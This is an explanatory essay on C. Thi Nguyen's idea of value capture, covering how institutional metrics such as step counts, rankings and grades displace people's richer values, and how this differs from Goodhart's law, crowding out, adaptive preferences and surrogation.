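# Value capture: how measured proxies displace people's own values

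## What value capture is

Value capture happens when a person or group adopts a simplified version of something they care about, usually a number from an institution or device, and lets it govern their decisions without adapting it. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2024), in *Value Capture*, introduces the idea with a story about a relative who had planned a long trip through Europe with two old friends, John and Shelley. The relative was looking forward to museums, operas and long dinners, but John and Shelley wore Fitbits, wrist devices that count steps. They would not go to the opera because it added too few steps, and they cancelled dinners when they had not yet met the day's goal.

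Nguyen guesses that step counts crowded out art and friendship for the two without their ever deciding that steps mattered more. The count was clear, and nothing comparable measured an evening with a friend. Even for someone who only wants exercise, a step count leaves out a good deal, such as the company of a team or the calm of paddling a canoe across a lake. Manufacturers know how to make a watch that counts steps, but not one that measures whether the wearer came home feeling restored.

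A value is something a person or group cares about and uses to judge how well things are going. A terminal value is one they hold for its own sake. A proxy is a simpler thing that people pursue or measure in place of a value that is hard to measure. A metric is a numerical proxy that someone counts by a fixed procedure. If John and Shelley bought their Fitbits to be healthy, then health was the value, walking was a proxy for it, and the step count was the metric.

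Value deliberation is the work of finding out what one's values are and adjusting them in light of experience. It is slow and often painful, and Nguyen describes value capture as a way of outsourcing it. Someone else has already put the value into words or numbers and built a way to measure it. People who adopt it immediately get a clear goal that others readily understand, but nobody tailored that goal to them.

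### The three conditions

The 2024 article defines value capture by three conditions, which in slightly plainer words are these:

1. An agent has values that are rich, subtle or only half formed, or is still developing such values.
2. The agent is immersed in some larger setting, often an institution, that presents an explicit expression of a value. This expression is typically simplified, standardized or quantified.
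3. That explicit expression, in unmodified form, comes to dominate the agent's practical reasoning (their reasoning about what to do) in the relevant domain.

The first condition means that the metric must have something to displace. If a goal was simple from the start, a score can replace it with little change. Nguyen's *Games: Agency as Art* (2020), his first long treatment of the subject, gives the language-learning app Duolingo as an example. In a passage that the philosopher Michael Ridge quotes in *The Value of Value Capture* (2021), Nguyen writes that learning a language is a clear target, so it translates into game-like goals "with little loss of content". One can doubt this, since people learn languages to read a poet or to talk to their in-laws, and an app's points don't follow either aim very closely. The 2024 article itself lists Duolingo, along with the Fitbit, among products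 whose users are hoping for value capture. People may well disagree about which values are rich enough to meet the condition.

The word "typically" in the second condition means the definition does not require a number. A written code or a slogan could qualify if it is explicit and comes from outside the agent. Nguyen concentrates on institutional metrics because he thinks they are the starkest case and because historians and social scientists have already studied their effects in detail. He expects there are many other forms.

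The third condition matters most. "In unmodified form" means that the agent uses the external value exactly as given, without interpreting it or adapting it to their own case. A walker might adopt a target of 10,000 steps but decide that a steep hill counts double and that dinner with a friend excuses her from the target that day. She would then be modifying the target, and to that extent she would fall outside the definition. In the story, John and Shelley took the daily goal as the device set it.

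Nguyen also says that he intends "dominate" as a strong word. The external value must become the dominant source of reasons for action in some domain; some influence is not enough. That domain can be limited, since a scholar might make decisions at work mainly by citation counts and never think of them at home. The travellers' case is so vivid because a measure of exercise came to determine how they spent a whole holiday.

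Nguyen gives no threshold for domination, and some cases will be borderline, such as a person who follows the count on most days but not all. His examples suggest looking at what people do when the metric conflicts with the richer value. Walkers keep chasing steps although their knees hurt, academics keep aiming at the top journals although the work bores them, and newspapers pursue clicks over their own sense of what is newsworthy.

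Nguyen also gives a shorter definition, in which value capture occurs when a person or group adopts a value from outside without fitting it to their own circumstances. This version is easier to remember but broader than the three conditions, because it does not require that the original values were rich or that the adopted value becomes dominant.

### Wholesale capture and application capture

A metric can take over at different points in a person's thinking. In wholesale capture, the person's stated value changes. For example, someone enters a career for the joy of it but ends up caring only about the money, and will say so if asked what matters to them.

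In application capture, the stated value stays the same, but the metric determines what counts as fulfilling it. Nguyen illustrates this with a hypothetical version of himself, an academic who cares about truth, wisdom and understanding and would describe his values in those words at any point in his career. Over the years, however, he comes to judge each article by its citations and the rank of the journal that printed it, and his career by his total citations and the rank of his university. He then starts to write more papers like the ones that did well on those measures. He still uses the words "truth" and "understanding" sincerely, but they no longer affect how he judges his work or chooses what to write.

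Nguyen suspects that application capture is just as common as the wholesale kind. He offers no count, and it would be hard to get one through a survey, because this academic would report the same values as before. An observer would have to look at how she evaluates particular pieces of work and what she does next.

Value capture can also differ in timing. A metric can replace values a person already holds, or it can cut short her effort to work out what she cares about. A prospective law student, for example, might take a magazine's ranking as the meaning of "best school" before asking what she wants from a legal education. The second kind is harder for the person to recognise. The academic can remember what she once looked for in a good paper, but the student may have no earlier value to compare with the ranking.

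### Groups, and people who choose it

The agent in the definition can also be a group. A philosophy department can come to care chiefly about student evaluation scores because its university collects them. In Nguyen's experience, a group may agree that it cares most about something like fostering curiosity but still make its day-to-day decisions by whatever clear metrics are on hand, which is another case of application capture. He writes "entity" instead of "agent" at one point in the definition because he suspects that some loosely organised communities have values without being cohesive enough to count as agents.

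Value capture can happen to groups as well as individuals, so it should not be read as a struggle between a free individual and a conformist society, a picture Nguyen rejects. People get the beginnings of their values from parents, teachers and friends, and often go on developing them with others, so getting a value from other people cannot be what makes a case one of capture.

Value capture can happen with or without the agent's consent. Brainwashing would count if it left a person with an external value that dominated their reasoning, and so would a willing choice that had the same result. Some people buy step counters because they expect the numbers to get them walking. Others adopt a profession's metrics to fit in or to avoid having to deliberate. Captured people need not feel torn or listless either. The capitalist who is "all-in for money" may be energetic and feel no conflict about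 his work. Nguyen calls such people "simplified". Consent and contentment are therefore not evidence against capture, which makes the idea harder to test than a claim of manipulation.

Nguyen treats value capture as a trade-off between efficiency and fit, and does not argue that it is always wrong. He thinks people usually see its benefits more clearly than its drawbacks.

### What the definition leaves out

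Most use of metrics is not value capture. Nguyen mainly contrasts value capture with the controlled use of a proxy, in which a person uses a metric but reviews it against their richer values and can change or drop it. He imagines wanting to feel good in his body, manage complex physical tasks comfortably, and lose the clumsy feeling that comes from too many hours at a laptop. This sense of health is hard to put into words, and nobody can consult all of it in the rush of an ordinary day, so he aims for a step count as a rule of thumb. After a few months, he asks whether he is happier and whether his body works better. He keeps the step count if the answer is yes, tries another proxy if it is no, and might keep the step count and add a few other goals if it is mixed.

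This person and a captured one may behave identically on a given day, both walking to reach their step counts. But the first will at some point judge how well the step count serves his health, and act on the answer. In application capture there is no such review, because the person uses the metric itself to judge whether things are going well. If he measures his health by his steps, he will always conclude that the steps have been good for it.

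It is easy to slip from controlled use of a proxy into value capture without noticing. Nguyen says that many cases seem to start as harmless uses of a proxy, and that he has heard many people describe putting on a Fitbit for health or happiness and finding, years later, that they had forgotten the larger goal. These anecdotes don't show how often controlled use turns into value capture, but they do suggest that a person has to keep controlling how they use a proxy, even if they had good reasons for adopting it.

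Someone who uses a ranking as one piece of information, but still decides by her own aims, is not captured either. A student who wants to work for immigration reform as a legal activist has good reason to care about a law school's rank, since a well-known school will give her influence. But she will weigh that against how well each school would teach her that work, and she may well turn down the highest-ranked school that admits her.

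The last exclusion covers values that people learn from others and then make their own. A friend talked Nguyen into jazz, especially the thrill of watching a live improvisation. At first he relied on her sense of what was worth hearing, but over time he found out what moved him in the music, and his way of loving jazz drifted away from hers. He suspects she would have been very disappointed if it had still matched her own ten years later. Similarly, someone may start from the values of a family or a religion and adjust them to their own temperament and place in the world. Nguyen calls this adjustment tailoring, and in his account the lack of tailoring marks a case as capture more than the value's outside origin does.

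### How the idea developed

The idea grew out of the philosophy of games. *Games: Agency as Art* has a chapter called "Gamification and value capture". Gamification is the use of points, levels and similar devices to motivate people in ordinary activities. Games give players clear, artificial goals for a while, and Nguyen thinks this is a large part of their appeal. Problems arise when a designer attaches equally clear goals to an activity whose real purposes are many and subtle. In response to the book, Ridge described value capture as the replacement of rich values by simplified ones, and argued that this can be good for people at risk of addiction. The 2024 definition is broader than Ridge's because it also includes values that are still forming.

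Nguyen's 2021 essay *How Twitter Gamifies Communication* drew a distinction that anticipates the third condition. It uses "design for gamification" for a technology that offers points, and "gamification" only for cases in which a user adopts the points as a primary motive. On this view, Twitter's scores are an invitation to change one's values, which users still have to accept.

The explanation of why capture might be bad changed most in these years. In the abstract of an August 2021 talk, also called *Value Capture*, Nguyen wrote that by internalizing metrics "we damage our own autonomy". He explains in a footnote to the 2024 article that an earlier, much simpler version of the paper rested on this claim, but that the claim did not hold up against the literature on relational autonomy. Philosophers in that field, many of them feminists, criticise idealized pictures of the self-governing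 person. To show that capture violates autonomy, Nguyen needed a standard that capture fails and ordinary social learning passes, and he had not found one that satisfied him. He remains undecided about whether a more refined version of the argument could work. In the article he instead argues that people who shape their own values end up with values that fit them better.

The journal abstract of Nguyen's *Value Capture* (2024) still emphasizes an older argument about autonomy that the article sets aside. It describes deliberation over one's values as a core process of autonomy and self-governance, much as the preprint's abstract calls it "a central component of our autonomy".

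Penguin published *The Score*, Nguyen's book for general readers, in January 2026. Jared Henderson writes in his reader's guide, *The games we want to be playing*, that the book began with people who assumed that a philosopher who loved games would also love gamification. Its central question is why scoring systems give so much joy in games but drain the life out of things when institutions use them. According to 99% Invisible's episode on *The Score*, value capture is central to the book, which opens with Nguyen's own case.

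He told the story again in an interview that Daily Nous reported in *Value Capture in Philosophy*. He went into philosophy for questions about beauty and the meaning of life, and in graduate school he learned that a survey ranked departments and journals by status. He became obsessed with moving up the ranking and started writing philosophy that bored him. According to 99% Invisible, nobody had told him to care about the rankings, but everybody around him talked in those terms, and he came to assume that success in philosophy meant climbing the list.

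## How value capture differs from Goodhart's law, incentives and adaptive preferences

Value capture is easy to confuse with several older ideas about people who chase a number or whose wants change. Goodhart's law is the closest, although Nguyen's article does not cite it. Any of the phenomena these ideas describe can happen without value capture, and some of them often lead to it.

### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

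In the early 1970s, central banks in several countries tried to control inflation by picking a monetary measure that had a stable relationship with it and making that measure a target. In most cases the relationship then broke down, as Thomas and Uminsky recount in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (2020). The economist Charles Goodhart generalized in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once someone uses it to control something. Most people know a later wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) credits Keith Hoskin with reformulating Goodhart's remark and Marilyn Strathern with popularizing it.

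Campbell's law, named after the psychologist Donald Campbell, is that the more people rely on a social statistic, such as test scores, to make decisions, the stronger the pressure to corrupt it and the more it distorts the activity it is meant to monitor. A school that drills its pupils for a test makes the scores less informative and may also teach the pupils less.

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) define a Goodhart effect more exactly, as occurring when optimizing a proxy destroys the statistical relationship between the proxy and the goal it stands for. In their model, a decision-maker has a true goal, G, which gives a number to every possible state of the world. She doesn't know enough to act on G directly, so she acts on a proxy, M, for example by accepting only states where M is above some threshold. They describe four ways acting on a proxy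 can go wrong.

Regressional Goodhart arises because M equals G plus noise. Whatever scores highest on M probably has a high G, but noise probably also raised its score, so its G tends to be lower than M suggests. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players by height alone. Tall players may be better on average, but the tallest is unlikely to be the best. Every inexact measure has this effect, but it is fairly mild because choosing a higher M still brings a higher G on average.

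Extremal Goodhart happens when selection pushes a proxy into a range where its usual relationship to the target no longer holds. For example, a wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than it can handle, so its highest readings go with more damage than the pattern at ordinary readings would suggest.

In causal Goodhart, the decision-maker's own action breaks the link between the measure and the goal. If a teacher changes her pupils' marks, the measure goes up but the pupils have learned nothing more.

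Adversarial Goodhart involves other people with aims of their own. In the usual example, which may not be real history, the British authorities in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras, and some people bred cobras to collect it. Campbell's law mostly concerns people who manipulate a measure because they know someone else will act on it.

Optimizing a measure too far can be useless or harmful. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call these the weak and strong forms of Goodhart's law. They prove that the form depends on the tail of the distribution of the gap between goal and measure (roughly, how often very large gaps occur), with longer tails making harm more likely.

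In all of these models G stays fixed, which makes it possible to say that the proxy has failed. In the 2000s, for example, England's health service set targets for waiting times in emergency departments. Thomas and Uminsky describe how some hospitals cancelled operations to move staff to the emergency room, or left patients queuing in ambulances. According to official figures, 90% of patients were seen within four hours, but in a survey only 69% of patients said they were. The gap is visible because the survey measured what people cared about, which was how long patients waited.

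To tell a Goodhart effect from value capture, one can ask whether the person pursuing the measure still judges the results by her original goal. In value capture, the measure has replaced that goal, so however hard she pursues the measure, she will never see a gap between it and her goal.

### Ten hours a week

Suppose a woman has 10 hours a week to divide between walking (w hours) and climbing with friends (c hours), and by her own values the week is worth √w + 2√c. The square roots mean that each extra hour of an activity adds less than the one before, and the 2 means that climbing is worth twice as much as the same time spent walking. She does best when a little more time on either activity would add the same amount. This happens when c is four times w, which gives 2 hours of walking and 8 of climbing.

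She then buys a device that counts her steps. She takes 5,000 steps in an hour of walking, but the device does not register climbing.

| Hours walking | Hours climbing | Steps | Her own value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 6.32 |
| 2 | 8 | 10,000 | 7.07 |
| 5 | 5 | 25,000 | 6.71 |
| 8 | 2 | 40,000 | 5.66 |
| 9 | 1 | 45,000 | 5.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 50,000 | 3.16 |

Up to 2 hours of walking, more steps go with a better week, so if she had never walked for longer, she would have good evidence that steps were a sound proxy. Past 2 hours the relationship reverses, much as in extremal Goodhart. The losses are small at first and then grow quickly, and giving up the last hour of climbing makes her week worse by more than giving up the first three. By the time she has maximised her steps, the value of her week by her own standards has fallen by more than half.

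Now consider three versions of this woman, all of whom end up walking for about 10 hours.

In the first version, someone pays her enough per step that she gives up nearly all her climbing. (Under this formula she would always keep a few minutes, because the first minutes are worth so much to her.) She knows what she is giving up and thinks the money is worth it. When the payments stop, she goes back to 2 hours of walking and 8 of climbing.

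In the second version she uses steps as a controlled proxy. She started counting them because she wanted better weeks, and for a while she just tries to raise the number. After a month or two she asks herself how the weeks have been and sees that the proxy has failed badly, because she misses her friends and finds the long walks dull. She then sets herself a limit of 10,000 steps or puts the device in a drawer.

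The third woman is captured. Her steps have gone from 10,000 to 50,000, so she reports that things are going five times as well as before. If her capture is wholesale, she will say that she wants steps. If it is application capture, she may still say that she wants to be healthy and enjoy her free time, but she will use the step count to judge whether she is succeeding. Either way, she has no reason to go back to climbing, because a week with 8 hours of it would be an 80% decline by the measure she now uses.

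The second and third women did the same thing, and both fell from 7.07 to 3.16 on the scale they started with. Under Goodhart's law, the woman still uses that scale and can see the loss, whereas a woman whose values have been captured no longer has the standard that would reveal it. One may ask why the original scale should still apply to a woman who no longer uses it, and by what standard she is worse off, but the two women differ in what they can notice whatever the answer.

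Capture can also occur without any Goodhart effect. Suppose the device had set a weekly target of 10,000 steps, and the third woman cared only about meeting it but, out of habit, spent her remaining time climbing. She would have the week that was best for her. If her knees later got worse or a climbing friend moved away, the best split of her time would change, but she would go on aiming for 10,000.

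The example is tidier than real life. Domination need not be total, and a captured person may still notice sore knees or a friend's complaint, even if these carry little weight in her decisions. Nobody's values come as a formula either, so even the second woman would have only a vague sense that her weeks had got worse, and she would have to trust that sense over a precise count. It may therefore be harder to keep controlling a proxy than the table suggests.

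### Perverse incentives and crowding out

A perverse incentive is a reward or penalty that leads people to act against the purpose behind it. The bounty on cobras is one example, and paying the woman to walk would be another if the payer's aim was to improve her weeks. The natural test is to remove the incentive, since people who only wanted the reward should then stop. Nguyen distinguishes between pursuing a reward and coming to value it in the case of law schools, where administrators may have had to chase a ranking without changing their own values, while many applicants came to care about the ranking itself.

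Payments and fines can also weaken motives people already had, an effect economists call crowding out. The best-known evidence comes from *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000), which studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa over 20 weeks in 1998. The centres closed at four in the afternoon, and a teacher had to stay with any child whose parents were late. For the first four weeks the researchers only counted late arrivals. Then six of the centres, picked at random, began to charge 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for a delay of ten minutes or more, while the other four served as controls. At the start of week 17 the six centres dropped the fine without explanation.

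The fine increased late arrivals. The six centres that imposed it averaged 8 late arrivals a week per centre beforehand, about 16 while it was in force, and nearly 19 in the four weeks after it ended. In the control centres, the average fell from 10 to about 9 and then about 8. The average of 16 includes the first few weeks of the fine, when lateness was still climbing. Once lateness had levelled off, removing the fine made no significant difference.

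Gneezy and Rustichini offer two main explanations and say that they cannot rule out either. The first is that parents learned from the fine how the centre would respond to lateness. Their contract specified no consequence for it, and they may have feared that the centre would turn their child away if they were late too often. A small fine suggested that nothing worse would happen, and they could go on believing this after the fine ended. The second is that parents had thought of the teacher's patience as a favour they should not abuse. The fine turned it into a service with a price, so they felt free to buy as much as they liked.

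Only the second explanation is a case of crowding out. Another experiment by the same two researchers gives it some support. Everyone received a flat fee for taking a 50-question IQ test, and people who could also earn a tenth of a shekel per correct answer did worse than people who were told nothing about payment for answers. The day-care result may not hold everywhere, though. In later online surveys that described a similar situation, respondents said that a fine would make them late less often, and they returned to their earlier answers once the fine was removed. Gneezy and Rustichini expect that a large enough fine would have worked.

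Even if the fine crowded out the parents' sense of obligation, it did not capture their values. Crowding out takes away a reason that people used to act on, whereas capture gives them a new standard for judging how things are going. A parent who pays the fine for coming late does not think a week with three fines went better than a week with one, and would be happy to pay nothing. The test is whether the person treats the number as a measure of success or just as a cost.

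The Haifa parents also show that removing an incentive is an imperfect test for capture. They kept coming late after the fine ended, probably because of what they had learned about the centre or how they saw the teachers. Similarly, the woman whose payments stop might keep walking because she has discovered that she likes it, or because her old climbing partners have found someone else. If she goes straight back to climbing, that is good evidence she was never captured, but if she doesn't, we still need to find out how she judges her weeks.

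### Adaptive preferences and value drift

Values can also change because a person's options are limited. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster calls the result an adaptive preference. He uses the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. The fox stops wanting what he cannot get, through a process he neither chooses nor notices. This spares him some frustration, but his low opinion of the grapes is not evidence of how they taste.

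Suppose the only climbing wall in the woman's town closes. She now walks for all 10 hours, and after a while she tells people that climbing was never that much fun. Her week is the same as the captured woman's, with 50,000 steps and a score of 3.16 on her original scale. But with no climbing available, this is the best week she can have. If she is making a mistake, it is about how much fun climbing was.

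The captured woman gave up climbing while the wall was open and her friends were waiting there. This suggests a test of whether the person could have had what she stopped wanting. John and Shelley, the travellers with the Fitbits, could have gone to the opera. Reopening the wall would be a further check, because an adaptive preference may well fade once the option returns, but a new climbing wall would not change how the captured woman scores her week.

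Value capture and adaptive preferences can overlap. A young academic who cannot find a job that leaves time for slow, difficult work may persuade herself that such work is overrated, and also start judging her papers by their citations. The first change makes the second easier, because she no longer misses what citations leave out. But an adaptive preference does not require a metric or any other ready-made statement of value.

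Value drift is a broader term for slow change in a person's or community's values, in any direction. It can come from age, new friends or moving to another country, or have no identifiable cause. Suppose that over ten years the woman gradually loses interest in climbing, until the 2 in her formula has become ½. Her best week is now 8 hours of walking and 2 of climbing, and her device shows 40,000 steps. Someone who saw only the data would think the step count had almost replaced her own values.

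Her new value, unlike the captured woman's, does not copy anything. She still weighs walking against climbing in her own way, and the weights would shift again if she came to dislike walking. One can therefore tell capture from other kinds of drift by checking whether the new value matches an explicit outside expression that the person uses without adjusting it. Nguyen's taste in jazz drifted away from that of the friend who taught him to like it, which is close to the opposite of capture. Capture can also be sudden, and it need not replace an earlier value.

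### When the incentive comes first

Real cases often involve both incentives and value capture. An institution attaches rewards to a metric, people pursue the metric for the rewards, and some of them come to care about it for its own sake. For those people, what began as an ordinary incentive, perhaps a perverse one, has become value capture. The change may be gradual, and their behaviour may stay the same throughout.

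Accounting researchers have studied something close to value capture, called surrogation, in which a manager starts to treat a measure of the firm's strategy as if it were the strategy. If a delivery company wants to be reliable and tracks the share of parcels that arrive on time, a manager who surrogates will see no difference between reliability and that share. She might refuse to hold a van for ten minutes to collect a hospital's urgent order, because the delay would make the other parcels late.

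Tying pay to a measure appears to make surrogation more likely. In *Lost in translation*, Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012) ran two experiments on performance pay and found that surrogation was less common when managers' pay depended on several measures of the same strategic aim. Having several imperfect measures may remind people that none of them is the aim itself. But according to the abstract of *Surrogation*, a later accounting paper, the presence of a measure was enough to produce the effect without any pay attached. The paper also supports the view that surrogating takes less mental effort than keeping the measure and the strategy apart.

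In *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems* (2013), Choi and colleagues found that managers who had helped select a strategy were less prone to surrogation. This fits Nguyen's claim that people can avoid capture by helping to shape their own values, but supports it only indirectly. The strategy belongs to the firm, and a manager may confuse it with a measure without caring deeply about either. Her confusion would be value capture only if the measure also displaced richer values of her own or kept her from forming them.

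The order of events matters because the remedies differ. If a hospital manager cares about patients but games a waiting-time target to keep her job, removing the target should free her to do what she already wanted to do. If she has spent years learning to see a good department as one that meets its targets, removing the target may leave her unsure what to aim for, or looking for another number. If she also sets targets for other people, she may well pass the measure on to them with new rewards attached, sincerely believing that it is what good care means.

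## Why institutions simplify values and why people adopt the result

Nguyen explains value capture in two stages. First, institutions have reasons to produce narrow, rigid measures. Second, people have reasons to adopt those measures as their own goals, even though they could report the numbers and otherwise ignore them. His explanation of the first stage draws on several decades of work by historians and sociologists. His explanation of the second, which is psychological, is more speculative, and much of it is original to him.

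### Numbers made for strangers

The historian Theodore Porter looks at what numbers do for business and government to explain their prestige in public life. In *Trust in Numbers* (1995, reissued 2020), he questions the usual explanation, that this prestige comes from their success in the natural sciences. In a 2026 interview with Yascha Mounk, *C. Thi Nguyen on Why Measuring Everything Ruins Everything*, Nguyen says Porter wanted to know why politicians and administrators keep using figures even when they know the figures are bad.

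Porter's answer is that institutions need information that people far away can use. A written description can be subtle and fit its case closely, but readers need to share a good deal of background with the writer to understand it. A number requires much less shared background, because its designers have decided in advance what counts and left out whatever only an insider would understand. Strangers can then read the number and add it to others of the same kind. If this is right, even a more careful designer could not put the context back without making the number less useful to people far away.

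Measures of land show the trade-off. People in England once measured land in hides. A hide was as much land as an average family needed to live on, whereas an acre is a fixed area. Suppose a family can live on 40 acres in a river valley but needs 160 acres on a moor. If a king gives one soldier a hide in the valley and another a hide on the moor, the areas differ but each soldier can support one family. If he gives them 80 acres each, the soldier in the valley can support two families, while the soldier on the moor has only half the land one family needs.

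The hide therefore looks like the better measure for paying soldiers fairly. But to say how big a hide is in a given place, someone has to know how good the soil is, how many fish and deer there are, and what happens in a drought. The neighbours may know all this, but an official in a distant capital doesn't, and he can't check a local assessor's answer. Acres are easier, because any surveyor can count them. Societies tend to give up measures like the hide when they move from local government to large central bureaucracies, according to Nguyen's essay *The Limits of Data* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2024), which takes the example from Porter.

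The political scientist James C. Scott describes many such local measures in *Seeing Like a State*. Irish families who lived mainly on milk and potatoes called a holding a "farm of one cow" or a "farm of two cows". In nineteenth-century France, people measured fields in days of work, so a steep and rocky field could count for twice as much as a flat one of the same area.

Scott also makes clear that the old measures were often unfair. A lord might lend grain in small baskets and demand repayment in large ones, and insisting on heaped bushels instead of level ones could raise his rents by 25%. A measure that depends on local judgement gives power to whoever does the judging. A peasant might well have preferred a bushel that was the same everywhere because, although rigid measures ignore local differences, they are harder to cheat with.

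### What a state can see

Officials want what Scott calls legibility. A forest or village is legible if they can understand it from standard records without knowing it at first hand. His main example is forestry in Prussia and Saxony in the late eighteenth century, when officials were worried about wood shortages and timber revenue. Johann Gottlieb Beckmann had his assistants walk side by side through a sample plot, carrying nails in five colours for five sizes of tree. They put a nail of the matching colour in every tree, then used the number of nails left over to work out how many trees of each size there were. With figures like these, foresters could estimate the timber in a whole forest.

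Their tables left out most of what local people used the forest for, such as grazing, winter fodder and medicines made from bark. This was reasonable for forecasting revenue. But foresters then began to replant the forests to match the tables, with trees of one species and one age in straight rows. Peasants lost the food, grazing and raw materials they had depended on. The first generation of trees did extremely well, and since it could take 80 years to mature, the method looked like a success for a long time. But over two or three generations of pure spruce, timber production fell by 20 to 30 percent, largely because the first trees had used up soil that the old mixed forest had built.

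The forestry example shows how a simplified description can become a plan for changing the thing it describes, though it is not a case of value capture, because the foresters had wanted timber all along. Porter (1994) makes the same point about quantification in general in *Making Things Quantitative*, where he says that it brings in new meanings and makes old ones disappear. Nguyen suggests that something similar happens to a person who adopts an institution's metric, since she starts to arrange her life around the few things it counts.

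Institutions also need standard categories, because they can't add up answers that people give in their own words. Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star studied such categories in *Sorting Things Out*, which Nguyen discusses in the Issues in Science and Technology essay. One of their examples is the International Classification of Diseases, which health authorities use to compile statistics on causes of death. It has separate categories for falls from a chair, a bed, a wheelchair, a commode and playground equipment. For falls in the natural world, it has one category for cliffs and another for everything else, including trees and haystacks. A researcher studying farm accidents therefore couldn't tell from the coded data whether someone fell from a tree or a haystack.

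Adding a free-text box doesn't help much. When Nguyen enters grades in his university's database, he can type notes in a small blank space beside each one. The system stores the notes but can't combine them, so hardly any trace of them remains in the figures senior administrators see.

### From written comments to the grade point average

Nguyen gives every student essay two evaluations, several paragraphs of comments and a letter grade. He can adapt the comments to what the student was trying to do. He may concentrate on the prose of a student who wants to be a journalist, or ask a nurse how an ethical theory would work on a ward, and he can refer to conversations they have had in class. A dean or an employer can understand the letter grade without having met Nguyen or the student.

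Schneider and Hutt argue in *Making the Grade* (2013) that grades in American schools began as an intimate way for teachers, parents and students to communicate, mostly to help the student learn. In the late nineteenth century, reformers who were trying to build a national school system wanted grades to mean the same thing everywhere, so that students could move between schools and the schools could coordinate. To make grades uniform, the reformers gave up their local meaning.

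Letter grades date from this period. *Teaching More by Grading Less (or Differently)* mentions a student who received a B at Harvard in 1883. By 1884 Mount Holyoke was using A to E, with E for any score below 75%, and in 1898 it added an F. But in 1912 Starch and Elliott, cited by Schneider and Hutt, reported that grading varied greatly between subjects and between teachers. Administrators could compare Bs from different schools long before they had good reason to think the grades meant the same thing.

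The grade point average removes another layer of detail. On the usual American scale, an A is worth 4 points, a B 3 and a C 2. A student with a B in every course has an average of 3.0, as does a student with As in half her courses and Cs in the other half. An admissions officer can sort thousands of applicants by this number in seconds and discard everyone below a cutoff, but he will not see that the second student is excellent at some things and struggles with others.

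Hutt and Schneider (2020), in *A Thin Line Between Love and Hate*, trace the demand for comparable assessments to many groups besides administrators. Americans wanted schools to reward merit, and as the country became more connected, this meant comparing students who would never meet. Ambitious parents wanted grades that would count elsewhere. In 2015 twelve civil rights organizations defended standardized tests, arguing that some of these tests provided the only consistent and objective data on unequal outcomes. Qualitative comments from thousands of teachers could hardly have provided such data.

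### Why a better metric would still be rigid

Nguyen's argument doesn't require anyone to mean harm or seek control over others. A charity that works in many countries, for example, has to collect information from people who don't know one another, combine it, and act on it. Its staff come from different backgrounds and change over the years, so it needs procedures that all of them can carry out in the same way.

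The same pressure can produce something like a metric even where people have tried to avoid one. Mounk's example is the letter of recommendation for graduate school, which is meant to describe a student in detail. Readers have learned to look at the last line, where "recommend", "strongly recommend" and "enthusiastically recommend" are code for how good the student is. In Nguyen's experience, admissions committees use the code for a rough first pass, then return to the text for the real decisions. This is closer to controlled use of a proxy than to capture, and it is possible because the letter keeps the description and the code together. By contrast, Rotten Tomatoes, a website that combines film reviews into a score, takes only the verdict from each review.

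Nguyen accepts that institutions can design better metrics, but he thinks that even a good one has to be applied in the same way to everybody. Most American states set the limit for drivers at a blood alcohol level of 0.08%, although some people are impaired below it and others only well above it. The limit is meant to prevent impaired driving, but police officers have no repeatable way to judge impairment at the roadside, and any of them can use a breathalyser. A minimum voting age of 18 is a similar substitute for judging maturity.

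Giving weight to how well schools serve poor communities could likewise improve a law school ranking, but the ranking would still use the same weights for everyone, including applicants who want to go into tax law. A website could instead let each applicant choose her own weights. Her list would suit her better, but it would differ from her friends' lists, and an employer could not use it to compare candidates. A measure becomes less useful to institutions as people gain more freedom to adjust it.

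Some values may have no single right measure, even in principle. In the interview with Mounk, Nguyen borrows an argument from the philosopher Elizabeth Barnes that what counts as health depends on a person's interests. An Olympic athlete may need a knee that performs at its peak for four years, while someone else may want one that lets her walk without pain for the rest of her life. Ranking all knees on one scale would require choosing between these interests or combining them in fixed proportions.

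Stephen Downes objects that the trade-off between context and portability applies only to data gathered from many people in many settings. Data about one person in one setting can be as detailed as anyone likes. His objection is fair against claims about data in general, since a runner who keeps a diary of her distances, moods and sore muscles collects data without losing much context. But Nguyen's argument concerns the numbers that large institutions produce and pay attention to, and he says in the interview that he is not asking whether a sensitive enough science could measure everything. Still, Downes's point suggests that people might protect themselves by keeping records that nobody else needs to read.

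A metric can therefore serve an institution well and still be a poor goal for a person. Body mass index, which relates weight to height, is a useful warning sign for a whole country. If the national average suddenly drops, there may be a famine, and officials should investigate. But Nguyen thinks that just trying to lower the number is a terrible way for a person to manage her own health.

### Why people take the numbers to heart

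Most people who work in institutions have to use such numbers, but they can do so without caring about them. Nguyen has to report his citation rates to administrators, but he can treat them as information or as a joke. Researchers have documented people who go further and make rankings and indices their own goals, but why they do so is a separate question.

Part of Nguyen's answer is that people trust numbers too readily. Cognitive fluency is psychologists' term for how easy or difficult information feels to process. People often take ease as a sign of truth, which is sensible up to a point, because they tend to find things easier to follow in fields they know well. But in experiments Nguyen cites, people were more willing to accept a claim because it was familiar or printed in a more legible font, neither of which affects whether it is true.

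Nguyen suggests that numbers benefit from the same effect, since nearly everyone is used to them. An applicant might accept a school's rank over her own vague sense that she would be happier somewhere else, partly because the rank is easy to take in. He cites historians and sociologists for the claim that people give figures more credit than they deserve, but no experiment showing that fluency is the reason. Familiarity with numerals can't be the whole explanation, because many people find a table of mortgage rates much harder to follow than a friend's advice, and fluency should make them trust the friend. The fluency explanation works better for a single rank or score, where higher is plainly better.

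Believing a number is also different from caring about it. Fluency might lead someone to believe that the top-ranked school is the best one, but she would still need to want the best school. Fluency therefore seems to explain application capture better than wholesale capture. An academic who already wants to write good papers only has to believe that citations show which papers are good.

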